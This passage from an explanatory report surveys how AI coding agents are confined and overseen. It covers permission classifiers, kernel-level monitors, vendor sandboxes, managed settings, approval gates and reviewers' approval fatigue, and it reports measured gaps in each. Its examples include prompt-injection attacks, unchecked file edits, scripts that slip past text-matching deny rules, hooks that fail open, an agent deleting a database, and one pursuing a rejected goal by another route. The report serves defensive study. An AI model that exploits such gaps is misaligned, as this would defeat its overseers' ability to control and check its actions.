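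A fixed script also can't show how often a working agent takes an unchecked path. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier model decides whether to allow an action. They gave the agent 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "stale" jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. When the usual command was missing, the agent often instead edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects, though it wasn't trying to evade the classifier.

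The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions. Fifty-one were edits that never reached the classifier, and the classifier approved another 64. Anthropic reports a much lower miss rate, 17%, on ordinary use, where fewer requests are so close to the limit of what the user authorised. *Metis* (2026), a proposal for checking tool calls, argues that a gate must report which paths it covers because different tools can produce the same effect.

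### Coverage and meaning

When an agent reads a file through a tool, a control in the harness receives the tool's name, the file path and the point in the conversation where the model called the tool. A control in the kernel receives a request to open that path, along with the process that made the request and its parent process. The kernel control receives the same request whether the agent is summarizing the file for the user or following a planted instruction to copy it.

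The shop's $400 refund would be even harder to judge from the kernel. The amount is visible in the harness, in the call to the refund tool, but the kernel handles an encrypted connection to the payment processor that looks the same for a $40 refund. A kernel control could only block every connection to the processor or let both refunds through.

Kernel records also include programs unrelated to the agent, and somebody has to install the control on the agent's machine. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

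Monitoring tools have the same division. *AgentSight* (2025), a paper on a monitoring system, observes that tools for tracing an application miss what happens outside its process, while tools for tracing system calls can't distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes connecting the layers with a check that uses the agent's purpose and the source of its inputs to list the permitted operations. The kernel then enforces that list on the tool's processes.

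### Turning written rules into kernel checks

Zheng and colleagues examined how many of developers' existing rules for agents a kernel could enforce. They collected instruction files from 64 popular code repositories in May 2026 and split them into 2,116 statements. An AI pipeline labelled the statements, and people reviewed a sample of 100. About 64% of the statements (1,361) were instructions to do or avoid something.

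Of those rules, 17% concerned only reasoning or style, such as explaining a change before making it, and 38% depended on the contents of a file. The remaining 607 rules, or 45%, were about events the kernel can observe. Most of these depended on only a single event, such as "Never push to main directly." The others, 16% of all the rules, depended on the order of events or the movement of data, such as a requirement to run tests before each commit.

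Zheng and colleagues say that such rules require enforcement by the operating system. Their count supports only the weaker claim that the operating system could enforce them. A code-hosting service, for example, can also enforce the rule about the main branch.

Many of the rules are also too vague for a kernel to apply. For example, "the full test suite" doesn't identify a specific command. ActPlane therefore has a language model read the rule and the repository and write a precise version. One such rule kills any attempt to commit code unless the test command has finished successfully since the last change to a source file. A compiler then turns the precise rule into settings for checks in the kernel.

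ActPlane enforces rules about data by attaching labels to processes and files. A process that reads a file of secrets acquires a label, which spreads to the processes it starts and the files it writes. A rule can block network connections from any process with the label, even one that never opened the original file. The agent can add rules while it works but can't weaken those loaded before it started.

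A rule can block an operation before it takes effect, kill the process after the operation, or notify the agent and let the operation proceed. When a model translated the 607 rules, 66% of the resulting clauses only notified the agent, 29% blocked the operation, and 5% killed the process. A team could therefore install a kernel-level control whose rules mostly only notify the agent.

ActPlane's main test used 190 short coding sessions based on 38 rules. In 114 of them, the agent broke a rule directly through a tool call, through a script, or through a harmless-looking file that triggered the forbidden action. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations. Three controls that examined only tool calls detected 34% to 40%, and missed almost all of the violations hidden in other files. But ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 sessions where the agent followed the rules, nearly always because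 the translated rule was too broad.

The headline score, 75.8% correct outcomes, counts a violation as resolved only if the agent goes on to comply. It therefore partly measures how well the agent responds to correction and isn't a blocking rate. When Zheng and colleagues replaced ActPlane's explanations with a bare refusal, detection barely changed, but resolved violations fell from 86 to 27. An agent that knows only that its commit failed may try another way of committing.

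Another test used 361 workplace tasks from a safety benchmark, with rules that a model had written from each task's description. Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended in unsafe behaviour, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. The 28 it missed involved harmful chat messages, harmful text inside files, and changes inside other services, such as an upload or a database edit. For the changes inside services, ActPlane had a suitable rule but no hook on the route the agent took. Permissions in the service or database itself could cover that route.

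ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session, and at most 8.4% to a demanding job, compiling the Linux kernel.

### Letting a model judge system calls

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) also intercepts system calls, but uses a language model to decide the cases that fixed rules don't settle. It holds each relevant call before the kernel carries it out. A list of 60 standing permissions settles nearly 97% of these calls, such as requests to run ordinary system programs, and stored decisions from earlier in the session settle almost all the others. The model makes the remaining decisions, about eight of some 28,000 on an average task. It receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for making it, and judges whether the system call is necessary and safe.

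AgentBouncer also sends web traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, so the model can examine the full web address and the contents of each request.

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer with 340 attacks on an agent that was fixing real software bugs. They delivered the attacks through text in the task, malicious tools, planted scripts and poisoned repositories. The attacks succeeded 99.4% of the time without a defence and 10.6% of the time (36 attacks) with AgentBouncer. In runs without an attack, the agent fixed 73% of the bugs with AgentBouncer, about the same as the 71% it fixed unsupervised. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and less than half a cent in model costs to a task that otherwise took a minute.

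In one attack, a tool described as a validator for code changes did validate them, but it also deleted a system file of group passwords. Both the tool call and its output looked harmless. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent went on to fix the bug. A rival system, AgentSentinel, also identified the deletion as harmful, but it reviews events and kills the process only after they occur, so the file was already gone. In 24 of the 340 attacks, AgentSentinel killed the process only after the attack had taken full effect.

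Joos and Pradel then removed the model and had AgentBouncer refuse everything outside the standing permissions. No attack succeeded, but the agent fixed only 8% of the bugs because it couldn't save changes to the source code. Evidently, every attack it attempted needed at least one call that AgentBouncer intercepted and the standing permissions didn't allow. AgentBouncer therefore had a chance to stop those attacks, and it relied on the model to distinguish them from the work the user wanted. So most of the 36 successful attacks in the main test resulted from errors of judgement. Two came from reusing an earlier permission too broadly.

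Most of the model's errors were on calls that looked harmless by themselves, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Attacks that wrote malicious code into a file that runs whenever a shell starts also succeeded 5 times out of 20. The model could identify which file the agent wanted to change, but not what the agent would write there.

AgentBouncer is an enforcing gate for the calls it intercepts, but its language model is too complex to meet Anderson's size requirement for a reference monitor. Joos and Pradel therefore offer no formal guarantee and recommend using AgentBouncer alongside narrow permissions and auditing.

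Argus, another kernel-level defence, was similarly limited by judgement. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how it derives the agent's permissions from the user's own request. Argus holds network transmissions and changes outside the project folder until a permission covers them or a second model approves them. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the agent, Argus cut the attack success rate from 97% to 39%. Instructing the model to ignore commands in tool outputs had almost no effect.

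Argus did best against attacks that needed conspicuous system calls, such as running the attacker's program or sending out a credential. At least 73% of those attacks failed with each of the four models tested. Many attacks planted in web pages, local files and search results needed only another file read or web request, and between 20% and 47% of them failed with three of the models. Kashyap and colleagues exclude one case from Argus's guarantees, in which an attack makes the agent write incorrect content into a file the user asked it to edit. The agent has permission to change that file, and Argus doesn't check whether the new text is correct.

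## Which limits in coding agents are enforced, and by what?

ActPlane, AgentBouncer and Argus are research systems. Most developers rely on the controls built into their coding agent, and one product usually combines several kinds. Claude Code, for example, has written instructions, permission rules, hooks, a sandbox, and administrator-managed settings. Most of these are lines in text files, often in the same folder, and the files look much the same whether the operating system enforces a line or only the model reads it.

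Vendors change these controls often. The details of Claude Code given here were current in late November 2026.

Suppose the shop's developer runs Claude Code in the project folder. A neighbouring folder, exports, holds the only copy of last year's orders, and the developer wants the agent to leave it alone.

### Instructions and permission rules

The developer could write "never change anything in exports" in CLAUDE.md, but Anthropic states that such a line doesn't change what Claude Code allows.

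The Claude Code program enforces permission rules. When the model outputs a tool call, Claude Code checks it against the deny, ask and allow rules, in that order, and applies the first rule that matches. If a developer denies every command of the AWS command-line tool, a narrower rule that allows listing files has no effect. A developer can also deny a whole tool, and Claude Code then stops offering it to the model.

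Claude Code checks shell commands by comparing their text with the patterns in its rules. It splits a compound command into its parts, looks inside loops and nested commands, and strips common wrappers such as `timeout`. It asks the developer about any command it can't fully analyse. But many differently written commands can start the same program. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form of the command that the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

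Rules about files have a similar gap. If the developer denies edits to exports, Claude Code applies the rule to its own editing tools, to file commands it recognises in the shell, and to shell redirections, but not to a script that opens files itself. The command Claude Code checks contains only the script's name, so the agent might write a tidy-up script with a wrong path, and running it could empty exports.

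If no one has written any rules, Claude Code's permission mode determines how often it asks for approval. The starting mode varies with the customer's plan. In Manual mode, Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking and asks before running other shell commands. Bypass mode skips the prompts, even for writes to the folder that holds the project's Claude Code settings, and Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated container or virtual machine. The developer chooses the mode unless a setting forbids it.

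A developer can also widen access without opening a settings file. Choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command saves an allow rule that covers future sessions anywhere in the repository. If a repository comes with its own rules, Claude Code applies the deny rules immediately but the allow rules only after the developer accepts a trust dialog that lists them.

Deny rules have one exception, which applies on machines with neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login. On those machines, a mod (a plugin that the developer installs and whose code runs inside the Claude Code program) can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. The model and other settings files still can't override the deny rule.

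### Hooks that fail

A hook is a program that Claude Code runs at a set point in a session. Claude Code has no hooks by default. A hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name and inputs, and can block the call based on whatever logic its author wrote.

The hook returns its result partly through an exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, code 2 blocks the call and code 0 leaves the decision to the permission rules, unless the hook also prints a decision. Most Unix programs report failure with code 1, but Claude Code normally treats that code as a fault in the hook and lets the action go ahead. A check that follows the Unix convention can therefore detect the forbidden edit and display an error without blocking the edit.

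A mistyped path has the same result, because the hook never starts. The same happens when a hook hangs. Claude Code cancels most hooks after ten minutes by default, and the call then continues through the normal permission checks. Anthropic tells customers not to count on a stalled hook "to act as a gate". Since version 2.1.295, hooks that run a command or call a web address can be set to block the action if they fail. It is worth testing how policy hooks written before that version behave when they fail.

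Some hooks can't stop an action even when they work. A hook that runs after a tool call is a record-only control for that call, because the tool has already run. It can send the model an error message, and the model may then repair the damage. A hook set to run in the background doesn't block the action either.

Anthropic's advice on hooks and permission rules is slightly circular. Its permissions page recommends using a hook to inspect the full text of a command. Its hooks page warns that the filter deciding which commands trigger a hook is "best-effort", and recommends permission rules for a hard allow or deny. A hook without the filter avoids that problem by running on every shell command, but it still has to infer what a script will do from the command.

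One setting, at the user, project or local level, turns off every hook except those an administrator has deployed.

### How the operating system confines a command

The sandbox covers the tidy-up script. On macOS, coding agents use Seatbelt, a built-in sandboxing system. The harness writes a profile that lists what a command may do, then runs the command under it. Cursor's *Run Modes* explains that the profile applies to the full tree of subprocesses, so a script started by another script has the same limits. If any of these processes tries to write to exports, the kernel blocks the write, however the original command was worded.

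On Linux, many agents use bubblewrap, a small program that runs a command with its own view of the computer, using a kernel feature called namespaces. The command can write to the project folder, but other folders are read-only or absent. A separate network namespace can block its internet access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex also uses seccomp, a kernel filter that blocks chosen system calls. Cursor uses Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts a process's access to files, and falls back to bubblewrap.

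A sandboxed command that needs some internet access can connect only to a proxy, which checks each destination against a list and makes the approved connections itself. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so the command can't alter it.

The proxy can still be wrong about which address a hostname points to. Codex looks up each hostname and blocks those that point to private addresses, such as those of a company's internal servers. OpenAI says this reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of DNS rebinding, in which a hostname's address changes after the check. It recommends that customers who expect such attacks add controls at a lower network layer.

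Claude Code's built-in editing tools run outside the sandbox, but the deny rule on exports covers them. Claude Code also merges the paths and domains in its permission rules into the sandbox's configuration, so when the sandbox is on, the kernel applies the same deny rule to scripts. Merging can also widen access. A rule that lets the agent fetch pages from a domain adds that domain to the sandbox's allowed list, so shell commands can connect to it too.

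When the sandbox is on, sandboxed commands run without a prompt by default, even if the developer has a rule to ask before every shell command. A more specific rule, such as one for pushing code, still produces a prompt. Skipping the general prompt makes sense for exports, which the sandbox protects. It makes less sense for uncommitted work inside the project folder, where the sandbox allows writes and the prompt may have been the only check.

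PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a security vendor's guide to these settings, lists a parameter that lets the model request that a command run outside the sandbox. Claude Code accepts this parameter by default. The developer can also exempt particular commands. Commands that run outside the sandbox go back to the ordinary permission rules. The sandbox itself is off by default and fails open, as the first section described. An administrator has to change each of these defaults before the sandbox becomes an enforcing gate.

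### What a confined process can still do

OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, warns that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network access in its environment. A sandbox that limits only writes to the local disk would not have protected PocketOS's database, because the agent just read a token from a file and sent one request to Railway. The sandbox would have had to hide the file or block the connection.

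Cursor's sandbox, as documented in November 2026, would probably have let the agent read the file but blocked its connection to Railway. By default, Cursor's agent can read files outside the project without asking. A stricter mode that asks first was added on 1 October 2026, but developers have to select it. Sandboxed commands can connect to a default list of package registries and development services. The list has no Railway address, so the deletion request would have failed inside the sandbox, and the agent would have needed approval to run it outside. The list does include github.com, the broad domain in Docker's warning, as well as gitlab.com and every address under googleapis.com.

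GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, hides some credentials from the commands it sandboxes. According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, a command receives a placeholder instead of the developer's real Git password. A local proxy swaps in the real password only when the request goes to an approved destination over an encrypted connection. A malicious package therefore can't read the password and send it elsewhere, but it may still be able to use the password, since the proxy will supply it for a push to an approved server.

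The masking covers Git, GitHub's command-line tool and any environment variables the developer lists. It doesn't cover secrets in credential files, where PocketOS's agent found its token. If the developer approves a command to run outside the sandbox, that command gets its ordinary environment, which can include the real values.

Vendors also differ in how they protect the project's .git folder, which holds its history and hooks. If a sandboxed command could plant a Git hook, the hook's code would run later, possibly when the developer uses Git outside the sandbox. Codex makes the whole folder read-only, so ordinary commits fail inside its sandbox. Cursor protects the hooks and the configuration file. Copilot CLI makes the repository's Git metadata writable, which lets the agent commit but leaves more for the developer to check.

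### Settings the developer can't override

The limits described so far depend on settings that the developer can edit. An organisation can also deploy managed settings to its developers' machines. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, these take precedence over user settings, project settings and command-line options. An administrator can use them to require the sandbox, forbid bypass mode, keep the organisation's hooks running and ignore permission rules set by anyone else. When managed settings are present, a mod can't by default approve anything that a deny rule blocks.

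Managed settings don't change what each control covers. A managed deny rule still matches the text of a command, so it misses the same scripts that a developer's own rule would miss. An administrator who wants to protect exports has to require the sandbox, make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, keep the agent from bypassing it, and add a deny rule for the editing tools. Tool servers need separate restrictions, because neither the sandbox nor a rule about file edits limits what they do.

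Managed settings also apply only to Claude Code, so a developer can avoid them by using another agent on the same laptop. A developer with administrator rights can edit the managed file, and in a small company every developer may have those rights. The usual remedy for such edits is device-management software that restores the file on a schedule.

Administrators can weaken their own policy by accident. A company may set policy in Anthropic's web console and also in a file on each machine. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of the others. If someone sets only a default model in the console, the deny rules in the file stop applying. Claude Code shows no warning, although its status command lists the source it skipped. An administrator can merge the sources instead.

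Anthropic has had to decide separately how each kind of faulty policy fails:

- If the managed file isn't valid JSON, the format it has to use, Claude Code refuses to start.
- If the operating system denies Claude Code permission to read the file, sessions start without that policy. An administrator who makes the file readable only by the root account, perhaps to protect it, switches it off.
- Most invalid on-off values in the sandbox settings count as the strictest choice. The setting that makes Claude Code exit when the sandbox can't start is an exception. Claude Code discards an invalid value there, so that a typing error doesn't stop work across the company.

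A policy file on a laptop doesn't reach sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud either, so those need a policy from the console.

### The other products

The products differ most in what an agent needs to get past a limit, which may be a person's approval, a classifier's approval, or only a route that the control doesn't check. The table gives each control's class in the vendor's default configuration, for the effect named. "Developer" means whoever runs the agent.

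| Product and date | Control and effect | Default | What gets an action past it | Who can disable it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Nov 2026 | Deny rule: running a given program | No rule | A form of the command that the rule doesn't match | Developer, unless managed | Bypassable |
| Claude Code, Nov 2026 | Hook before a tool call: the calls it checks | No hook | A failed or stalled hook | Developer, unless managed | Bypassable |
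| Claude Code, Nov 2026 | Hook after a tool call: the same calls | No hook | Nothing needed; the tool has run | Developer, unless managed | Record-only |
| Claude Code, Nov 2026 | Sandbox: shell commands writing outside permitted folders | Off | An exemption, a permitted request to leave, or a sandbox that can't start | Developer, unless managed | Bypassable; a gate once an administrator closes these |
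| Codex on a laptop, June 2026 | Sandbox: commands writing outside the workspace or using the network | On | A person's approval | Developer, with one option | Bypassable by the developer; a gate for the agent while on |
| Cursor, Nov 2026 | Sandbox: shell commands writing outside the workspace | On in the recommended mode | A classifier's approval | Developer, unless the team restricts modes | Bypassable |
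| VS Code with Copilot, Nov 2026 | Terminal rule: running a given command unapproved | On for risky commands | A command that VS Code misreads or that Copilot approves first | Developer, unless managed | Bypassable |
| Copilot CLI, Nov 2026 | Sandbox: commands writing outside permitted folders | Off | A person's approval | Developer, unless managed | Bypassable; a gate if the enterprise requires it and forbids bypass |
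| Copilot CLI, Nov 2026 | Sandbox: connecting to the internet | Allowed | Nothing needed | Not applicable | No control until someone restricts it |
| Codex cloud, June 2026 | Container: internet access while the agent works | Blocked | Nothing the agent can do itself | Whoever configures the environment | Enforcing gate while internet access is off |
| Copilot cloud agent, Aug 2026 | Firewall: connections from the agent's shell commands | On | A sophisticated attack | Repository administrator, unless the organisation decides | Bypassable |
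| Copilot cloud agent, Feb 2026 | Branch limit: pushing to the main branch | On | A person merging the change | GitHub | Enforcing gate |

Codex has the strictest defaults of the local agents. Its sandbox blocks network access and limits writes to the workspace, and the agent has to ask before going beyond those limits. A developer can turn off both the sandbox and the approval requests with one command-line option. If a developer allows network access, the agent's commands can connect anywhere unless the developer also turns on a separate proxy that restricts destinations, which is off by default. The sandbox may not work inside a Docker container. In that case, OpenAI suggests running Codex without its sandbox and relying on the container for isolation, but warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the Codex credentials.

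Codex also asks for approval before any tool-server call that the tool's author has labeled as destructive. This check relies on accurate labels, so it can't catch a destructive call if the author left the label off.

Cursor's recommended mode, Auto-review, became the default in May 2026. It runs shell commands in a sandbox when it can and sends those that need more access to a classifier. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can retry it outside after the classifier reviews it. The kernel enforces the sandbox, but the classifier, which is a language model, can allow commands to run outside it. Run Everything mode uses neither the sandbox nor the classifier.

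A project can include its own Cursor sandbox file, whose values override those in the developer's file. Cursor lists a value for the project's file that disables the sandbox entirely. A team administrator's policy overrides both files, but a developer without such a policy should read a downloaded project's sandbox file before running an agent in that project.

In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, setting a terminal rule to "false" makes matching commands require approval but doesn't block them. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and warns that the editor can misread some shells' syntax. In Copilot sessions, the software may approve a read-only or sandboxed command before checking the rules, in which case a matching "false" rule produces no prompt. Sessions that work in a separate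 copy of the project always run tool calls without asking for approval. The terminal sandbox was still in preview in November 2026, and experimental on Windows.

Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that enabling a sandbox doesn't guarantee that data stays on the machine, since permitted connections and tools outside the sandbox have separate controls. The Copilot sandbox allows outbound connections by default, according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* states that Copilot CLI blocks the local network by default, while the Copilot desktop app allows access to it.

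GitHub (2026) launched these sandboxes as a public preview in June and lets companies enforce them through device-management software. Even when an administrator requires the sandbox, a developer can turn it off for the rest of a session with one command if the policy also permits bypass. Microsoft goes further than Anthropic in restricting rival tools, though only within its own editor. When a company's managed Copilot settings apply, VS Code disables its Claude and Codex integrations, which would otherwise run under different rules.

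### Firewalls around cloud agents

An agent running in the vendor's cloud can't access the developer's laptop, but it still has a copy of the code and often has credentials and an internet connection.

Codex's cloud service runs each task in two phases. During setup, the container has internet access and any secrets the customer has configured, so it can install packages. The service then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off internet access before the agent starts. A planted instruction that the agent reads in the second phase can't make it reveal those secrets, because the container no longer holds them. The service removes the secrets even if the customer gives the agent internet access, though the code can then leak.

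A firewall limits which internet hosts GitHub's cloud agent can reach. It is on by default and allows GitHub's own hosts plus a recommended list of package registries, container registries and similar services. When the firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning for reviewers to the pull request (the proposed code change), showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

As of August 2026, GitHub says the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, and works only inside GitHub's own Actions environment. It doesn't cover tool servers or the setup steps that a customer configures. GitHub also says that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall, and that customers shouldn't consider it a comprehensive security solution. The exception for tool servers matters most in practice, because a customer who connects the agent to a chat service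 or an issue tracker gives it a way to send out text that the firewall never checks.

Repository administrators can turn the firewall off or add addresses to its list. Since April 2026, an organisation can make these decisions instead (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026), but by default repository administrators still make them.

GitHub's limits on the repository work independently of the firewall. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* (February 2026 version) states that the agent can work in only one repository and can push only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/". GitHub's server can refuse any other push, whatever happened inside the agent's container. The agent also gets only those of the organisation's stored secrets that someone has assigned to it. If its pull request would trigger an automated workflow,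 which might have more access than the agent, the workflow waits until a person with write access approves it.

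## Does an approval prompt hold the action until a person decides?

Codex asks a person before a command leaves its sandbox, and GitHub holds some of its agent's workflows until someone with write access approves them. These are approval gates, which pause an agent until a person accepts or rejects an action. For an approval gate to work, the software has to hold the action while the person decides, and the person has to look closely enough to reject a bad one. Researchers have tested both requirements and found that each can fail.

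### Four conditions for a stop

Developers often build agents on a framework, a library that supplies most of the harness. In July 2026 Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, tested the approval, cancellation and timeout features of six open-source frameworks in *Stop Means Stop*. Khan first wrote down what an operator would expect of them:

- While a run waits for approval, none of its actions that need approval takes effect.
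- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When the run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- Once the operator sees that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when it hands over an email for delivery.

No framework formally promises all this, but Khan argues that the features' names and documentation imply it. LangGraph, for example, describes its approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points", which an operator could easily take to mean the whole run. None of the six frameworks met all the conditions.

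### The action next to the gate

Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $100. The agent reads the letter about the torn coat and outputs two tool calls in one turn. One would refund $400, and the other would email the customer that the money is on its way. The framework runs the two calls in parallel. The refund stops at the gate, but the email has no gate and goes out immediately. A minute later the manager sees a paused run and rejects the refund, but the customer has already received the email promising it.

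Khan calls this a sibling leak. It appeared in all five frameworks that offer approval before an action: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no gate for an action to bypass. The tests used small fixed programs with no language model, so the results depend only on the frameworks. A faster decision from the manager wouldn't help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to the program that delivers the decision.

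To find out which actions run before approval, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, each with one approval gate. LangGraph divides a workflow into steps and runs all the actions in a step together. All 577 actions in the same step as the gate ran during the pause. The 363 actions that depended on the gate did not run, nor did the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. LangGraph's gate therefore holds whatever comes after it on its own branch. In the shop, the refund waits, but the manager wrongly assumes that the email waits too.

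Khan then had four language models plan three tasks known to trigger the problem and ran their plans in LangGraph. In 215 of 1,200 runs, a consequential action took effect during the pause for approval. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o, 19% for Llama 3.3 70B, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for a DeepSeek model. The action took effect during the pause whenever a model requested it in the same turn as a harmless lookup.

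Khan's workflow put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. If the approval had come directly before the action, the action would presumably have waited, like the 363 dependent actions in the random workflows, and only the lookup would have run early. The 215 leaks measure how often models produce the plan that triggers the leak, and a developer can avoid much of the harm by placing the approval directly before the action.

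Models rarely produce that plan on ordinary tasks. On τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and Claude requested a consequential change in 71 turns, never in the same turn as a lookup. They tended to gather information in parallel and then make changes one at a time. However, GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 turns that included a change. Claude never did.

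This is only a habit, and the task can override it. Khan wrote five tasks that each needed two independent changes, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, and GPT-4o requested both changes at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also induce the pattern. When a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, while Claude did so in 7. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and these rates may not hold for newer models.

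### Actions that repeat or arrive late

After an approval, LangGraph runs the paused part of the workflow again from the beginning. If that part charged a customer's card before the approval prompt, it charges the card again. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, and Khan reproduced it in the Python and JavaScript versions. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK save completed work and didn't repeat it.

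Cancellation often fails because the tool is running in a separate thread, which the framework can't interrupt. In all five Python frameworks, such a tool could complete its action after the run appeared cancelled to the operator. In LangGraph's JavaScript version, even a tool without its own thread did this.

The frameworks differed most on timeouts. In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework, an action still took effect after the program had reported a timeout. In CrewAI, the caller waited past the deadline and the action still finished. OpenAI's SDK doesn't let developers set its timeout on a kind of tool that it can't stop, so they learn about the problem while writing the program.

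Khan also found 13 public bug reports of such failures. Six concerned repeated work, two concerned cancellation, and five concerned runs with several approvals pending. None described an action that completed while a person was deciding whether to allow another. Operators may not notice when this happens, but for now the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

### A gate outside the framework

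A framework can make parallel actions wait for the gate, which slows the agent, or let them run before a person decides. Khan argues that the only other option is for a component outside the step's own schedule to admit each action. Khan built one, SoundGate, which runs as a separate program. A developer puts a wrapper of about 20 lines around each tool. The wrapper submits the action to SoundGate with a run identifier and an action key, and performs the action only if SoundGate releases it.

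SoundGate holds any action marked as needing approval until a decision arrives. If the action is rejected, SoundGate refuses it from then on. It also refuses anything that a cancelled run submits late and any action it has already released, which prevents the second card charge. SoundGate recognises a repeated action by its key, so the framework has to reuse the same key each time it repeats the action.

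SoundGate releases actions that nobody has marked as needing approval, even during a pause. The shop would have to mark the email too, and the manager would then get two prompts. It would be simpler to have the workflow send the email only after the refund succeeds.

When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the consequential actions routed through SoundGate, none leaked. In a separate test on 20 customer-service episodes, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. A version that saves every decision to disk before replying takes roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds, far less time than a person needs to read a prompt.

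SoundGate fails closed, meaning the wrapper refuses to act if it can't reach the gate. Each decision must carry a code computed with a secret key, so a program without the key can't forge an approval. Khan proved that a model of SoundGate's core logic has the required properties and tested the real code against the model. This work exposed two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice.

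The guarantee depends on complete mediation, so it doesn't cover a tool that a developer forgets to wrap. If the tools can connect only to the gate, as the first section described, a forgotten tool fails visibly. File writes and communication between local programs need their own restrictions. SoundGate is an enforcing gate only for the actions these restrictions cover, and is otherwise a bypassable control. It also can't recall an action after releasing it.

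### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tool servers. Its version of 28 July 2026 recommends that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. In technical standards, "should" conventionally marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason, while "must" marks a requirement. The same page uses "must" for certain data fields in every request, but not for human confirmation. It also recommends that applications show users which tools the model can call, and developers may choose the form of interaction.

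The first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), had the same recommendation. Because this is only a recommendation, an application can run every tool call without asking anyone and still comply. Buyers therefore can't tell whether a product asks for approval from the fact that it supports the protocol.

The July version added a way for a tool to pause during a call and request input from a person, such as confirmation. The client collects the answer and then sends the original call again, according to *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, from the vendor newsletter TinyFish. The article also cites US National Security Agency guidance that the protocol doesn't directly enforce idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no further effect. The tool's author therefore has to prevent the second call from repeating earlier actions. For example, if a tool charges a card before requesting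 confirmation, the second call could charge the card again, as in LangGraph.

### How closely people look

Claude Code users approve almost all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so these rates don't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse. But a plan gives them more to object to, including design choices that have nothing to do with safety.

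Anthropic ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Early in a session, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they rejected about 5%. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue.

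Developers may be more careful with their own systems than the testers were, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. The artificial setting doesn't explain the decline, though, because it was just as artificial at the start of the session.

Surveys suggest that developers pay less attention to an agent's actions than to its code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. For some, that may have been a low-risk type, such as reading ordinary files. But developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, so knowing about the risk evidently doesn't ensure close review. The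 respondents were volunteers describing their own habits and don't represent all developers.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Product designers could easily misread it as trust. One interviewee rejected several requests, but the agent carried on by another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

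*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on files. Even an attentive person can judge only what the prompt shows. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Because all 290 reports involve harm, they can't show how often approval works.

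Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

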